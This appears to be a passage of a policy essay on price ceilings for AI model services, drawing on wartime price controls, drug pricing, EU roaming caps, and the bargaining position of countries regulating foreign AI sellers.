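A published formula makes favouritism visible. If the formula gives 70 cents and the order sets the price at 66, anyone can ask about the missing 4 cents. But officials still choose the inputs, and assuming an asset life of two years instead of four changed the hypothetical company's price by 50 cents. The formula therefore protects a company only if the authority must also publish and defend the inputs.

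When a company appeals a price ceiling, there has to be a rule for what it can charge until the appeal is decided. If the ceiling still applies, as it did in wartime, a company with a good case may lose money for months. If it doesn't, every company has a reason to appeal. A middle course is to let the company charge the higher price and owe a refund if it loses. Gas customers in the 1950s had little hope of seeing their refunds, but this approach suits AI because a company can use its billing records to identify exactly who bought each token and for how much.

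An expiry date makes a legislature decide again whether to keep price controls. The wartime price law was originally due to end in June 1943, and Congress had to renew it. But a known date also gives sellers a reason to wait until it passes. After most ceilings lapsed in mid-1946, Congress restored some of them, ranchers kept cattle off the market, and Truman gave up the meat ceilings in October. An AI law could instead end a ceiling when a set condition was met, such as four independent sellers offering models of similar quality, so that companies would have no fixed date to wait for.

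Splitting price-setting among several bodies makes capture harder but leaves each body with fewer experts. One office could measure costs, a commission could set the price, and a court could hear appeals. After *Slaughter*, Congress could probably protect the cost office from the president but not the commission. The commission would have to explain any difference between its price and the office's published estimate. The split would also add time to a process that already has trouble keeping up with token prices.

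### When the seller is abroad

Most countries would be setting prices for foreign companies. Suppose a country buys 100 million batches a year at $1 from a foreign company whose running cost is 50 cents, and caps the price at 60 cents. The company still makes $10 million a year there, which is better than leaving. But if customers elsewhere, who buy 9.9 billion batches a year, use the cap to bargain for a 1-cent discount, the company loses $99 million and does better to withdraw.

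Drug companies behave similarly. In a 2005 study of 85 new drugs in 25 countries, Patricia Danzon, Richard Wang and Liang Wang found fewer launches and longer delays where companies expected low prices. Some governments base their own drug prices on those of other countries, so a low price in one country can reduce a company's revenue in others.

Countries can cap prices together. When Europeans used their phones abroad in the early 2000s, the foreign network set the wholesale charge, and their home regulators had no authority over it. The European Union capped these charges in 2007, and companies kept offering the service because leaving the whole EU would have lost them too much business.

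The seller's government may also oppose another country's price controls. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services that fell mostly on American companies, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Trump would have had at least as much reason to oppose a Canadian price cap on American AI. An American authority could hold prices down at home and let companies charge more abroad, since foreign customers don't vote in American elections.

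An open-weight model running on chips inside the country strengthens the bargaining position of a smaller country's government. A foreign company can't withdraw the model, and the cost of running it limits what sellers of imported models can charge for the same work. The country would still have to import the chips, and the exporting country could stop selling them.
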